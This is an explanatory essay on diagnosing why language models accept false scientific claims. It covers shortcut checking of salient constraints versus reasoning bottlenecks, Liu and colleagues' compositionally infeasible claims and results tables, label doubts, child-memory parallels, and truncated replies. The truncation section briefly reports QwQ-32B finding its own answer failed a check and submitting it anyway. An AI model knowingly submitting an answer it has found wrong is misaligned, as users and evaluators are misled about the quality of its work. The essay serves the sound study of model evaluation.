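# Telling a Reasoning Bottleneck from a Strategy Choice When Language Models Fail

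## The two explanations for a failed check

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether given evidence supports a claim. A language model doing this task reads the claim and the evidence, usually writes intermediate text called a reasoning trace, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Models sometimes accept claims that the evidence contradicts, and this failure has two broad explanations. One is a reasoning bottleneck, in which the model cannot carry out the inference that would expose the error, even when it attempts it. The other is a strategy choice, in which the model uses a shallower procedure than it could carry out. Both produce the same wrong verdict, so to tell them apart researchers have to intervene by deliberately changing the input, the prompt or the model and seeing whether the failure changes too.

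*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for scientific claims. In one example that shows the difficulty well, the evidence is the list of eligibility criteria for a breast cancer trial. Patients need a confirmed diagnosis of primary invasive breast cancer, a primary tumour larger than 2 cm, and confirmed overexpression or amplification of HER2, a gene whose protein drives the growth of some breast tumours. The trial accepts only Japanese women who have had no earlier therapy for breast cancer. A true claim about this trial is that participants must have HER2-positive invasive breast cancer with a tumour over 2 cm. The false claim keeps the disease and the tumour size, but adds that such women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

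### Four ways to accept the false claim

A model that accepts it may have missed the nationality line. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues give the model the full trial report along with the relevant excerpt, so this one short line appears among a great deal of medical detail.

The model may instead have picked up the line but failed to combine it with the rest. To reject the claim, it has to apply the restriction to the women with HER2-positive tumours in the claim and conclude that only the Japanese women among them can enrol. This is a small inference, because the nationality line nearly refutes the claim by itself. The example is therefore a rather weak test of combining ability, and a capable model that gets it wrong has probably failed in some other way. The formal definition in Liu and colleagues allows such examples, since it covers errors that one piece of evidence can expose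 as well as those that require several. Their instructions for generating false claims are stricter and require that no single sentence be enough to expose the error.

A model could also check the tumour criteria, find them in the text almost word for word, and stop there. It would then never try to judge the part about ethnic background, so its ability to do that would be irrelevant.

The other possible explanation is that the model accepts claims too readily. In that case, it detects that the nationality line fits poorly with the claim but accepts the claim anyway because most of it is supported.

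The reasoning trace is of limited help in telling these explanations apart. A model that missed the line and a model that stopped early would both write traces that don't mention nationality. If a model mentions the restriction in its trace and then accepts the claim, it may have failed to combine the two, or it may have applied too generous a standard. The trace also may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

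### Two rules and a shortcut

Saying that a model checked too little requires a definition of a full check. Liu and colleagues start from constraints, the separate assertions in a claim that must all hold for it to be true. The false claim about the trial has at least three: the trial is for HER2-positive invasive breast cancer, women with tumours over 2 cm qualify, and geographic or ethnic background makes no difference.

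Write $E$ for the set of evidence pieces, $C(c)$ for the constraints of a claim $c$, and $\models$ for "entails". The closed-world rule is to accept a claim only if the evidence supports every constraint:

$$\text{accept } c \iff \text{for every } c_i \in C(c) \text{ there is } S_i \subseteq E \text{ such that } \bigwedge_{e \in S_i} e \models c_i$$

The set $S_i$ may hold one piece of evidence, or several that must be combined. The term "closed world" comes from earlier work on logic and databases, where anything the records fail to establish counts as false. The rule is a little weaker for claim verification, where rejecting a claim means only that the evidence does not establish it, and the claim might still be true.

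Under the open-world rule, a model accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it:

$$\text{reject } c \iff \text{there is } S \subseteq E \text{ such that } \bigwedge_{e \in S} e \models \neg c$$

Both rules lead to rejection of the false claim about the trial. Under the closed-world rule the constraint about ethnic background has no support, and under the open-world rule the nationality line contradicts it. The rules part ways only where the evidence is silent. If someone deleted the nationality line, the closed-world verdict would still be rejection, because no remaining criterion states that women of every background may enrol. The open-world verdict would change to acceptance. (Plenty of human readers would go along with that, since people tend to read silence in a list of entry criteria as permission.)

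So a lenient rule does not justify accepting the original false claim. An open-world checker can reject a claim as soon as it finds one contradiction, but it must look everywhere a contradiction could be before it accepts. Accepting properly under the open-world rule therefore takes about as much checking as under the closed-world rule.

Salient-constraint checking, the shortcut that Liu and colleagues propose as the models' default, drops that requirement. They define the salience of a constraint as how directly the evidence bears on it without any combining of separate pieces. Call the most salient constraint $c^*$. A model that uses the shortcut judges the whole claim by $c^*$:

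$$\text{accept } c \iff \text{there is } e \in E \text{ such that } e \models c^*$$

In the trial example, the tumour criterion can serve as $c^*$. One line of the report is enough to verify it, so the shortcut leads to acceptance. Liu and colleagues call the shortcut a hybrid because it keeps the closed-world requirement for positive support but applies it to only one constraint. They give no formula for salience, but in practice they treat a claim's main assertion as salient if one continuous stretch of evidence can verify it. This is a reasonable guess at what a model would check first, though a particular model might check something else.

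### Three things "strategy" can mean

People who discuss these failures use "strategy" to mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them.

"Strategy" can mean the procedure a model runs, which determines which constraints it checks and in what order. Full checking and salient-constraint checking are different procedures. "Strategy" can also mean the acceptance threshold, which is how much apparent support a model requires before it accepts an answer. Finally, it can mean effort, which is how much reasoning the model spends on carrying out its procedure. A model might try to check every constraint but give each one so little attention that it misreads the nationality line.

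Let $s$ be the support that a model finds for a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $t$ be its threshold, so that it accepts the claim when $s \geq t$. The procedure determines what goes into $s$, and the effort affects how accurately the model works $s$ out. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model that looks only at the tumour criterion might arrive at 0.9 for both the true and the false claim about the trial, so no threshold will separate them. If it checks everything competently, it might arrive at 0.9 for the true claim and 0.2 for the false one, and any threshold between those values will separate them. A model with a reasoning bottleneck attempts the full check but handles the part about ethnic background badly, and might end up with 0.8 and 0.7. A strict threshold would then reject many false claims, but also many true ones.

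The trial example shows the drawback of strictness. The true claim uses the term "HER2-positive", while the criteria refer to overexpression or amplification. A reader has to know that these mean the same thing, and a model that requires explicit support could reject the true claim because the criteria don't contain the exact term. Strictness also causes a problem within the false claim. Taken literally, the statement that women with tumours over 2 cm are eligible is wrong even without the part about ethnic background, because the trial excludes women who have had earlier therapy. Most readers apply a threshold too, and accept the statement as meaning that tumours of that size qualify.

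Liu and colleagues describe salient-constraint checking as the models' default procedure, attribute the differences between model families to the acceptance threshold, and conclude that the failure reflects "a reasoning bottleneck rather than a strategy choice". With the three senses separated, these statements can be read as consistent: models take the shortcut by default, some have stricter thresholds than others, and a model still cannot do the combining when a prompt pushes it past the shortcut. Without the last claim, the statements would seem to conflict, because a default shortcut is itself a strategy choice. It is hard to tell whether the experiments establish that claim, since showing that a model uses a shortcut does not show that it would fail without it.

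Prompts make this harder, because a single instruction often changes more than one thing. Under the study's baseline prompt, the model uses the evidence "to decide whether the claim is supported". In the closed-world version, it should answer "feasible" only if "all parts of the claim are explicitly supported". "All parts" affects the procedure, while "explicitly" raises the threshold. In another version, the model lists the claim's parts before judging them, which changes the procedure but also makes the model write more, so effort probably increases too. None of the prompts sets the amount of reasoning separately. If a model does better or worse under one of them, the result alone does not show which change was responsible.

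### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different results from interventions, but researchers need to check how the model responds to both the true claim and the false one to tell them apart. A model that rejects everything will reject the false claim about the trial without having learned anything about nationality.

| Explanation | Intervention | Predicted result | Remedy |
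|---|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | Quote the nationality line beside the claim | The model rejects the false claim | Better retrieval |
| Shallow procedure | Require a verdict on every constraint | The model rejects the false claim and still accepts the true one | A prompt or a fixed checking routine |
| Low acceptance threshold | Demand stronger support | The model rejects more false claims and more true ones | A threshold that suits the cost of each kind of error |
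| Too little effort | Allow longer reasoning | False acceptances become rarer as reasoning grows | A larger reasoning budget |
| Reasoning bottleneck | Any of the above | The model still cannot tell the false claim from the true one | Training, tools or a human checker |

The last column shows why the distinction matters in practice. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check summaries of clinical trials before patients see them. If the model accepts the false claim because it stops at the tumour criteria, adding one sentence to the prompt may quickly fix the problem. If it cannot combine the criteria, the same sentence will at best make it reject more summaries, whether or not they are accurate, and staff might mistake the extra rejections for improvement. The hospital would instead need a better-trained model, a program that compares each criterion with the summary, or a person who reads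 both.

We have to run the interventions before we can tell where a given mistake belongs in a general classification of model errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures into fundamental ones that come from the architecture and affect many tasks, limitations specific to particular domains, and robustness problems, where performance changes with minor variations in the input. A bottleneck in combining evidence might belong with the fundamental failures, while a mistake that disappears after a small change of wording looks more like a robustness problem.

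Real results will be less clear-cut than the predictions in the table, partly because both causes can be present at once. A model may use the shortcut and also be bad at combining evidence, in which case removing the shortcut only exposes the second problem. The two causes may even share an origin. Liu and colleagues suggest that checking only the salient constraint rarely leads to errors on the scientific text in training data, so models get little practice at checking more thoroughly. If they are right, models lack both the habit and the skill of full checking for the same reason.

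Researchers can also give the model the combined conclusion, in this case that eligibility is restricted to Japanese women with invasive breast cancer. This does not reliably distinguish the two explanations. A model that could not combine the criteria should now succeed, but a model that uses the shortcut may succeed too, because a single sentence now states the requirement about ethnic background and makes it salient.

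If a prompt that reveals nothing about nationality leads a model to reject the false claim and keep the true one, over many such pairs, the model evidently had the ability. A prompt that fails is much weaker evidence of a bottleneck, because the model may have ignored the instruction or listed constraints without judging them. Concluding that the full procedure does not help requires some sign that the model followed it.

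### The same question about children

Developmental psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1960s when they asked why young children remember less than older ones. Brown and DeLoache (1977), in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*, credit John Flavell with applying two terms to it. A child with a production deficiency does not use a suitable memory strategy unprompted, but can use it after training and then remembers more. A child with a mediational deficiency uses the strategy, unprompted or under instruction, but it does not help. The first closely parallels a strategy choice in a language model, and the second a reasoning bottleneck. A mediational deficiency requires that the child is actually using the strategy, and the equivalent requirement is easy to forget with language models.

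Flavell's team took that requirement seriously. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey and colleagues, 2021) describes the original experiment, in which experimenters pointed to a series of pictures and asked sixty children to point to the same ones in order. In one condition, the children waited 15 seconds with a toy helmet's visor over their eyes while an experimenter practised in lip-reading watched for the names of the pictures. Five-year-olds almost never said them. In Lyon's interview *John H. Flavell* (1993), Flavell recalled that the children failed to rehearse "even though they could rehearse if we asked them to". *Production Deficiency of Nonverbal Mediators in Young Children* (1968) reported a similar result with a non-verbal memory aid, which kindergarten children needed stronger suggestions than first graders to use.

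The replication, run by 17 laboratories, largely found the 1966 pattern, but in a weaker form. Many five- and six-year-olds named the pictures at least some of the time, so the deficiency was partly in how often children used the strategy. Something similar could easily be true of a language model that checks every constraint on one attempt and stops early on the next.

Brown and DeLoache had a sharper complaint, that the standard experiment showed some children were not rehearsing but did not show what they were doing instead. For language models, salient-constraint checking at least offers an answer, since it names the procedure a model runs in place of the full check. But testing it requires claims like the one about the Japanese trial, where the shortcut and the full check lead to different verdicts.

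## Building claims that shallow and full checking judge differently

Benchmarks for claim verification contain few claims like the false one about the Japanese trial. Benchmark builders usually take a true claim and change one prominent detail, such as a number, a label or the direction of a trend. For the trial, they might raise the minimum tumour size from 2 cm to 5 cm. Full checking would expose that error, but so would reading only the line about tumour size, so a model that rejects the claim could have used either procedure.

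### What ordinary false claims test

A claim is feasible if the evidence supports every constraint in it, and a false claim with one altered salient element is a standard infeasible claim. Liu and colleagues took claims of both kinds from three benchmarks, NLI4CT, SCITAB and SciVer. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) covers reports of breast cancer trials. Experts wrote true statements about the trials and then rewrote them as false ones of similar style and length. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a later version with four kinds of controlled, partly automated changes to the statements, which fits Liu and colleagues' description of their false claims. For *SCITAB*, which covers tables from computer science papers, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) prompted InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to reverse the meaning of true claims "with minimum edits", and human annotators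 checked the results. For SciVer, whose evidence includes charts from computer science papers, experts rewrote true claims with invented values, misattributed values or reversed relationships.

Liu and colleagues express the problem with such claims as a proposition. Write $c^+$ for a feasible claim, $c^-$ for a standard infeasible one and $c^*$, as before, for the most salient constraint. They assume that one piece of evidence contradicts $c^*$ in the false claim, and that every other constraint has a piece of evidence in its favour:

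$$\exists e \in E:\ e \models \neg c^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall c_i \neq c^*\ \ \exists e \in E:\ e \models c_i$$

Let $\mathrm{CWA}$ be the verdict of a full check under the closed-world rule, and $V_s$ the verdict of salient-constraint checking. Proposition 1 is that the two always agree:

$$\mathrm{CWA}(c^-, E) = V_s(c^-, E) = \text{reject}, \qquad \mathrm{CWA}(c^+, E) = V_s(c^+, E) = \text{accept}$$

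Both procedures check $c^*$, so both reject the false claim. Every constraint in the true claim has support, so both accept it.

Real benchmarks fit the assumption only roughly. Lu and colleagues worked through 100 SCITAB claims and needed 4.76 reasoning steps per claim on average, and at least three steps for 86% of them. Of the 60 false claims they sorted by type of error, 41.7% got the result of a calculation wrong, which a reader can rarely spot in a single cell, and 10% were "partially right". The NLI4CT experts had instructions to write statements that require several rows of a report, and Jullien and colleagues count 7.74 relevant facts per statement. So rejecting a false claim may require combining facts even if it differs from a true claim in a single word. Standard infeasible claims are easier to reject with the shortcut than the false claim about the Japanese trial, but not all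 of them are as easy as Proposition 1 requires.

There is broader evidence that benchmarks mostly reward matching. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied LLM-AggreFact, a collection of nine datasets that includes none of the three above. (They also co-wrote the study by Liu and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.) They had GPT-4o-mini write a reasoning trace for each of 30,400 examples and kept the 24,100 traces whose verdict matched the dataset's label. They manually reviewed 1,000 traces and identified six patterns of reasoning: matching a claim directly to a passage, handling implications, noticing missing evidence, combining several pieces of information, noticing a mismatch in scope, and checking a sequence of steps.

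Direct matching dominated, and Rao and Callison-Burch count 27,988 instances of it. That is more than the number of traces, so one trace can evidently count more than once, and the figure can't be converted into a percentage. The datasets differed a great deal. About half of the examples in AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, involved combining information. Step-by-step checking was rare in every dataset, reaching at most about 0.9%.

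A trace records how GPT-4o-mini checked a claim, which may not be the checking the claim needed. This matters less here because every trace in the analysis ended in the right verdict. If the traces are roughly faithful, direct matching was enough to get those examples right. But keeping only correct verdicts introduces a bias. It removed the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and claims that need more than matching are probably overrepresented among them.

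Rao and Callison-Burch then trained a small verifier with one billion parameters on the traces and sorted its mistakes by type. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common mistake was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the document's (5.3% of all examples), followed by failing to combine information from several sentences (4.6%). On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors were overly cautious rejections of true claims when the document did not state every component. This model is much weaker than the ones Liu and colleagues tested, but its mistakes show that the same training data can lead to both too much acceptance and too much rejection.

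### How to hide an error behind a supported constraint

To separate the procedures, researchers need false claims whose salient constraint is true. Liu and colleagues define a compositionally infeasible claim, $c^\dagger$, by two conditions. A single piece of evidence supports the salient constraint, and some other constraint $c_j$ conflicts with the evidence:

$$\exists e \in E:\ e \models c^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists c_j \neq c^*,\ \exists S \subseteq E:\ \bigwedge_{e \in S} e \models \neg c_j$$

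Proposition 2 follows directly: $V_s(c^\dagger, E)$ is acceptance and $\mathrm{CWA}(c^\dagger, E)$ is rejection.

The construction starts from a feasible claim and its evidence. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, reads both and builds a graph in three layers:

1. The bottom layer has five observation nodes, each a fact that appears literally in the source. For the breast cancer trial, these are its five entry criteria.
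2. Three context nodes each combine at least two observations. In the trial, one of them combines the diagnosis with the nationality restriction.
3. Three interpretation nodes each combine at least two context nodes into a broader conclusion, such as what the criteria as a whole imply about who may enrol.

GPT-5-mini then picks one context or interpretation node and corrupts it with a small change. In the trial, the node about Japanese women becomes one about women of any nationality. The model works out what follows from the corrupted node and writes a natural-sounding claim from that, leaving all five observations unchanged. Its instructions forbid altering numbers, swapping labels, adding new entities or using outside knowledge.

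An example from SciVer fits the intended pattern better than the trial does. A chart plots the accuracy of an object detector and a baseline at nine levels of image noise. The feasible claim is that at level 3 the detector scores about 0.37 and the baseline about 0.22. GPT-5-mini corrupted the node that limits this comparison to level 3, producing the false claim that the detector keeps a similar advantage across most noise levels. The gap at level 3 is real and easy to find, but to reject the claim, a language model has to compare the gap between the curves at several other levels.

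One author checked every candidate by hand and removed those that were ambiguous or accidentally true. That left 203 of 242 candidates for NLI4CT, 200 of 230 for SCITAB and 180 of 213 for SciVer.

### How the models did

Liu and colleagues (April 2026) gave eight proprietary models the new claims, along with about 200 feasible and 200 standard infeasible claims from each benchmark. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct verdicts on feasible, standard infeasible and compositionally infeasible claims, in that order.

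| Model | NLI4CT | SCITAB | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 / 94.1 / 88.7 | 75.5 / 93.0 / 91.0 | 55.9 / 92.5 / 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 / 91.1 / 84.7 | 79.0 / 92.0 / 82.5 | 78.4 / 84.5 / 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 / 91.1 / 76.8 | 84.0 / 88.0 / 77.0 | 78.9 / 87.8 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 / 85.1 / 73.4 | 58.5 / 81.0 / 67.0 | 66.7 / 59.2 / 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 / 86.6 / 73.9 | 87.0 / 89.0 / 74.0 | 75.6 / 87.3 / 60.6 |
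| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 / 91.6 / 82.3 | 66.5 / 91.5 / 83.5 | 65.3 / 90.6 / 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 / 91.6 / 86.2 | 75.0 / 92.5 / 89.5 | 52.6 / 94.8 / 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2 / 91.1 / 84.7 | 65.5 / 90.5 / 87.5 | 52.6 / 91.1 / 85.9 |

Every model did worse on the compositionally infeasible claims than on the standard ones, in every domain. The drop ranges from 5.4 to 14.2 percentage points on NLI4CT, from 2.0 to 15.0 on SCITAB and from 4.8 to 26.7 on SciVer. (The text of the paper gives 3.0 to 12.7 for NLI4CT, which does not match its own table.)

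With about 200 claims of each kind, the 95% margin of error on a difference is 5 to 9 points, depending on the accuracies. About a third of the 24 drops are within that margin, including all three for GPT-5.4, so they are too small to mean much individually. Accuracy fell in all 24 comparisons, which is better evidence of a real effect, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the models all judged the same claims.

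The size of the drop also depends on how hard the standard claims were. The average drop is about 8 points on SCITAB, where many standard infeasible claims already require a calculation, and about 13 on SciVer, where Liu and colleagues used only claims that a reader can check directly from one chart. Charts are also hard to read for other reasons, so the difficulty of the standard claims may not fully explain the difference.

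Liu and colleagues also tested whether larger models do better, using Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Larger models rejected more false claims of both kinds, but a gap between the two kinds remained. On NLI4CT, the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, rejected 93.6% of standard false claims and 73.4% of compositionally infeasible ones. The gap was narrower on SCITAB, and size helped little on SciVer.

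They read this as a structural weakness that scale does not fix. The SCITAB results give some reason to doubt this. With the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) set to 0, the smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5% of standard claims but only 27% of compositionally infeasible ones, a gap of 59.5 points. At 32 billion parameters, the gap was 8 points. GPT-5.4, probably a much larger model, had a gap of 2 points. Since the gap shrinks this much with size, it might well close in somewhat stronger models.

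### Wording, style and temperature

The new claims differ from the standard ones in more than structure. They tend to be longer, and GPT-5-mini wrote all of them. Liu and colleagues ran three checks to see whether such differences could explain the drop.

To test the effect of wording, they rewrote 50 standard infeasible claims from each benchmark in a longer, more formal style, keeping the same error. Accuracy barely changed, so length and formality are unlikely to be responsible. The rewrites did not add sweeping phrases such as "regardless of" and "across the plotted noise spectrum", which many of the new claims contain, so the test does not show whether models respond to those phrases.

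Their second check tested whether the generator's writing style affected the results. Gemini 3.0 Flash rephrased 50 of GPT-5-mini's compositionally infeasible claims per benchmark, and both models judged both versions. GPT-5-mini scored 86% on both versions for NLI4CT. It did better with its own wording on SCITAB (82% against 74%) and worse on SciVer (66% against 78%). Gemini 3.0 Flash's scores on the two versions never differed by more than 4 points. The results show no consistent sign that GPT-5-mini favours its own prose, but with 50 claims per benchmark, a 12-point gap is only six claims, so a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed.

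Liu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models on SCITAB at temperatures 0, 0.6 and 1. The gap appeared in almost every case, but its size varied widely. The smallest model's gap of 59.5 points at temperature 0 disappeared at temperature 1. They suggest that random sampling sometimes leads a small model to a correct rejection by accident. They used 0.6 for the main Qwen3 results. They ran the eight proprietary models at temperature 1, so those drops might have been somewhat different at a lower temperature.

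### How much the shortcut could explain

In Proposition 3, Liu and colleagues conclude that lower accuracy on $c^\dagger$ than on $c^-$ is diagnostic of salient-constraint checking as the default, while the absence of a drop supports full checking. They present this as a consequence of Propositions 1 and 2, but those propositions describe procedures that never make mistakes. A procedure that applied the shortcut perfectly would accept every compositionally infeasible claim, and a perfect full check would accept none. Real models accept some of these claims, and a model that checks every constraint will also show a drop if it misses less prominent errors more often. So although using the shortcut implies a drop, a drop is not enough to show that the model used it.

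The accuracy figures allow a stronger test than Proposition 3. The calculation below uses only the numbers in Liu and colleagues' table, but it does not appear in their paper.

A model that used only the shortcut would accept compositionally infeasible claims as often as feasible ones, because the evidence supports the salient constraint in both. On NLI4CT, Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 86.1% of feasible claims and 26.1% of compositionally infeasible ones, which rules out the pure shortcut for this model, at least with salience as Liu and colleagues define it. A model that checked only one constraint could still produce these rates, but it would have to pick the faulty one about 83% of the time, which would hardly be a shortcut. No other model comes close to the pure shortcut either, except possibly GPT-4o-mini on SciVer, which accepted 66.7% of feasible claims and 49.3% of compositionally infeasible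 ones.

Perhaps the model uses the shortcut only some of the time. Let $q$ be the share of compositionally infeasible claims on which it does, and write $a_+$, $a_-$ and $a_\dagger$ for the rates at which it accepts feasible, standard infeasible and compositionally infeasible claims. Suppose that on the remaining claims the model errs as often as it does on standard infeasible ones. Then

$$a_\dagger = q\,a_+ + (1-q)\,a_- \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a_\dagger - a_-}{a_+ - a_-}$$

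For Gemini 3.0 Flash on NLI4CT,

$$q = \frac{26.1 - 13.4}{86.1 - 13.4} = \frac{12.7}{72.7} \approx 0.17$$

The shortcut would then account for its behaviour on about 17% of the claims, with a range of roughly 7% to 28% from sampling error in the drop. On SciVer the estimate is $26.7/62.9$, or about 42%. Across all eight models, $q$ ranges from 7% to 21% on NLI4CT, from 3% to 35% on SCITAB and from 10% to 42% on SciVer. GPT-5.4 has the lowest value on each benchmark.

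This measure sometimes changes how the models compare. GPT-4o-mini lost only about 8 points on SciVer, one of the smaller drops there, but because it is generally so poor at telling true chart claims from false ones, those 8 points correspond to a $q$ of about 33%.

Another result in the paper suggests that these estimates are too high. Liu and colleagues report that, on average, models also accepted true claims with a compositional structure more often than ordinary feasible claims. Models apparently accept this kind of claim more readily, whether or not it is true. If so, 13.4% is too low a baseline for the claims on which Gemini does not use the shortcut. With invented but plausible acceptance rates of 20% for that baseline and 90% for true claims, $q$ on NLI4CT would fall from 17% to about 9%.

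The bigger limitation is that $q$ does not distinguish a strategy choice from a reasoning bottleneck. A model that never takes the shortcut could produce the same equation and figures. It might list every constraint and try to judge each one, but fail to put the relevant facts together on 17% of the claims. The hidden error would then not affect its verdict on those claims, and because everything else in them has support, the model would accept them at the same rate as feasible claims. So $q$ estimates how often the hidden error had no effect on the verdict, but the accuracy table does not show why. Liu and colleagues go on to supply the missing facts and change the prompt for this reason.

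### Doubts about the labels

Mislabelled claims would also produce this pattern. If some of the supposedly false claims are actually true, a perfect checker will accept them, and the table will count each acceptance as an error. If 17% of the NLI4CT claims were mislabelled, Gemini 3.0 Flash would show the same drop even with perfect checking.

Plain mislabelling on that scale is unlikely, because the models all saw the same claims. If 17% of them were true, GPT-5.4 should have accepted most of those too, but its results allow for only about 7% on NLI4CT and 3% on SCITAB. Ambiguous claims are a more serious worry, because a lenient model will accept ones that a strict model rejects. They could therefore lower Gemini's score while hardly affecting GPT-5.4's.

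The validation was weakest here because the author who checked the claims worked alone and saw the reasoning graph and the corrupted node alongside each one. A claim can look clearly false to someone who already knows where the error is. Liu and colleagues say that most of the candidates they rejected were ambiguous rather than wrong, so GPT-5-mini evidently produced ambiguous claims fairly often. A second annotator without the graph might have removed more of them.

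One of the paper's worked examples is debatable. A SCITAB table lists the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. The models use different methods to weight parts of their input, including one called TVmax. The input is the whole image, boxes around detected objects, or both. The corrupted node is that TVmax configurations "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings". In the table, TVmax has the highest accuracy with the image alone (66.17 against 65.97 for the best alternative) and with both inputs (69.28 against 69.17), but there is no TVmax result for boxes alone. Under the closed-world rule, a model should reject a claim built on this node because one setting lacks support. Under the open-world rule, there is a decent case for accepting the claim because no TVmax result contradicts it. A model that accepts it may therefore be applying the open-world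 rule.

Liu and colleagues may have computed the SciVer accuracies on all 213 candidate claims, including the 33 that their own annotator rejected, rather than on the 180 that passed validation. The two Claude models scored 83.1% and 85.9%, which match 177/213 and 183/213 but no whole number of claims out of 180. The drop would remain even if Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted all 33 rejected claims, because it would still have accepted 51 of the 180 valid ones, or 28%, compared with 12.7% of the standard infeasible claims. In that case, its $q$ on SciVer would be about 25% instead of 42%.

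The older benchmarks also have noisy labels, which makes the comparison fairer than it might otherwise be. Jullien and colleagues found that three volunteers who relabelled 100 NLI4CT test items matched the official labels 85% of the time on average. For SCITAB's false claims, Lu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Label noise only creates a drop if the new claims have more of it than the old ones, and nobody has measured whether they do.

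### Newer models and real misinformation

The accuracies in the table are as of early 2026 and may well be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released considerably stronger models. Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on these claims.

The closest results for newer models come from other tests. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition that pairs each scientific claim with an original table or figure, which supports it, and a slightly altered copy, which does not. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 judged both versions correctly in 74.4% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 70.2%. When the models made mistakes, they tended to accept the claim. A combination of three models gave both versions the same verdict in 96 of 352 pairs, and in 65 of those 96 the verdict was "supported".

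These alterations are mostly standard, such as a changed cell or a swapped legend, so the test has little bearing on hidden errors in combined evidence. But it does show that changing a single element can still make strong models fail, partly because a swapped legend may leave no trace in the image. Bao and colleagues also found mislabelled pairs, and the organisers confirmed the problem. In one pair, the only edit made a result more statistically significant, and the claim labelled as refuted was still true.

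When Fable 5 saw both versions side by side, it chose the supporting one 97.7% of the time. Seeing them together draws attention to whatever differs, as quoting the nationality line would in the trial example, so the result suggests that the model could judge many of the details it got wrong when it saw only one version. Alternatively, it may have spotted which image looked edited.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used 84 misleading health claims that people had actually made, each of which cites a real study and overstates or misinterprets it. These resemble compositionally infeasible claims because part of what they assert is in the study. Given the full study and a detailed prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 15.5% of the claims correct, GPT-5 15.9%, Qwen3-32B 23.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 38.6%.

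All four models accepted fewer claims when they had no study to read: GPT-5 7.5%, Sonnet 4.6 8.7%, Qwen3-32B 4.8% and Opus 4.7 12.7%. Salient-constraint checking would have this effect, because the study does support the most prominent part of the claim. The models may also have recalled some of the claims from published fact-checks, or rejected them on general grounds, and then followed the study once they had it. Ghafoor and colleagues included no true claims, so a model that called every claim incorrect would have got a perfect score.

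## Ruling out missing evidence and cut-off answers

A model may accept the false claim about the Japanese trial because its reply hit a length limit before reaching the nationality line, or because the text it received did not contain that line. Neither failure is evidence of a reasoning bottleneck or a strategy choice, so researchers need to rule out both first. Cut-off replies are easier to rule out, because the run's log usually records why the model stopped.

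### Replies that stop too early

Anyone who runs a language model sets a limit on its output, counted in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 school maths problems several times, changing only this limit. Accuracy rose from 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens to 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of the replies and accuracy was 51.55%, a score someone could easily mistake for a sign of mediocre arithmetic.

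Models that reason before they answer are more likely to be cut off. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them and left no room for an answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program picked some correct numbers out of the unfinished reasoning. Scoring programs can also misjudge finished replies. Three answer-extraction programs run on the same replies gave accuracies between 54.59% and 90.37%. In claim verification, a program that searches for the string "feasible" will also find it inside "infeasible" and count a rejection as an acceptance.

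*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, looks for cut-off answers. Three reasoning models each attempted 15 competition problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to answers being cut off. The sample is tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from 48% to 91%. Rathva seems to be counting problems rather than runs, since 34 of the 45 runs produced wrong answers.

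Rathva's account of the remaining errors is inconsistent. Rathva reports that only 12 runs finished on their own and that 11 of those were correct, so only one finished run could have given a wrong answer. But Rathva also describes a problem on which all three models finished and gave the same wrong answer, which would make at least three. Truncation was clearly common in either case.

Models tend to finish easy problems sooner, so high accuracy among finished runs doesn't show that the unfinished runs were heading for the right answer. Rathva reran one problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens and found a real error that the truncation had hidden. At the lower limit, the scoring program had taken an intermediate number, 16,777,192, as the answer of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. At the higher limit, QwQ-32B finished, tested its candidate answer of 34, found that it failed, and submitted it anyway.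 The correct answer was 797.

Counting the replies that reach the limit misses some unfinished answers. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a case in which Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model, had been trained further and 78.9% of its replies to school maths problems broke off inside the reasoning, although none had reached the limit. The model had produced its end marker too early, so a higher limit would not have helped. Researchers therefore also need to check that each reply contains finished reasoning and an explicit verdict.

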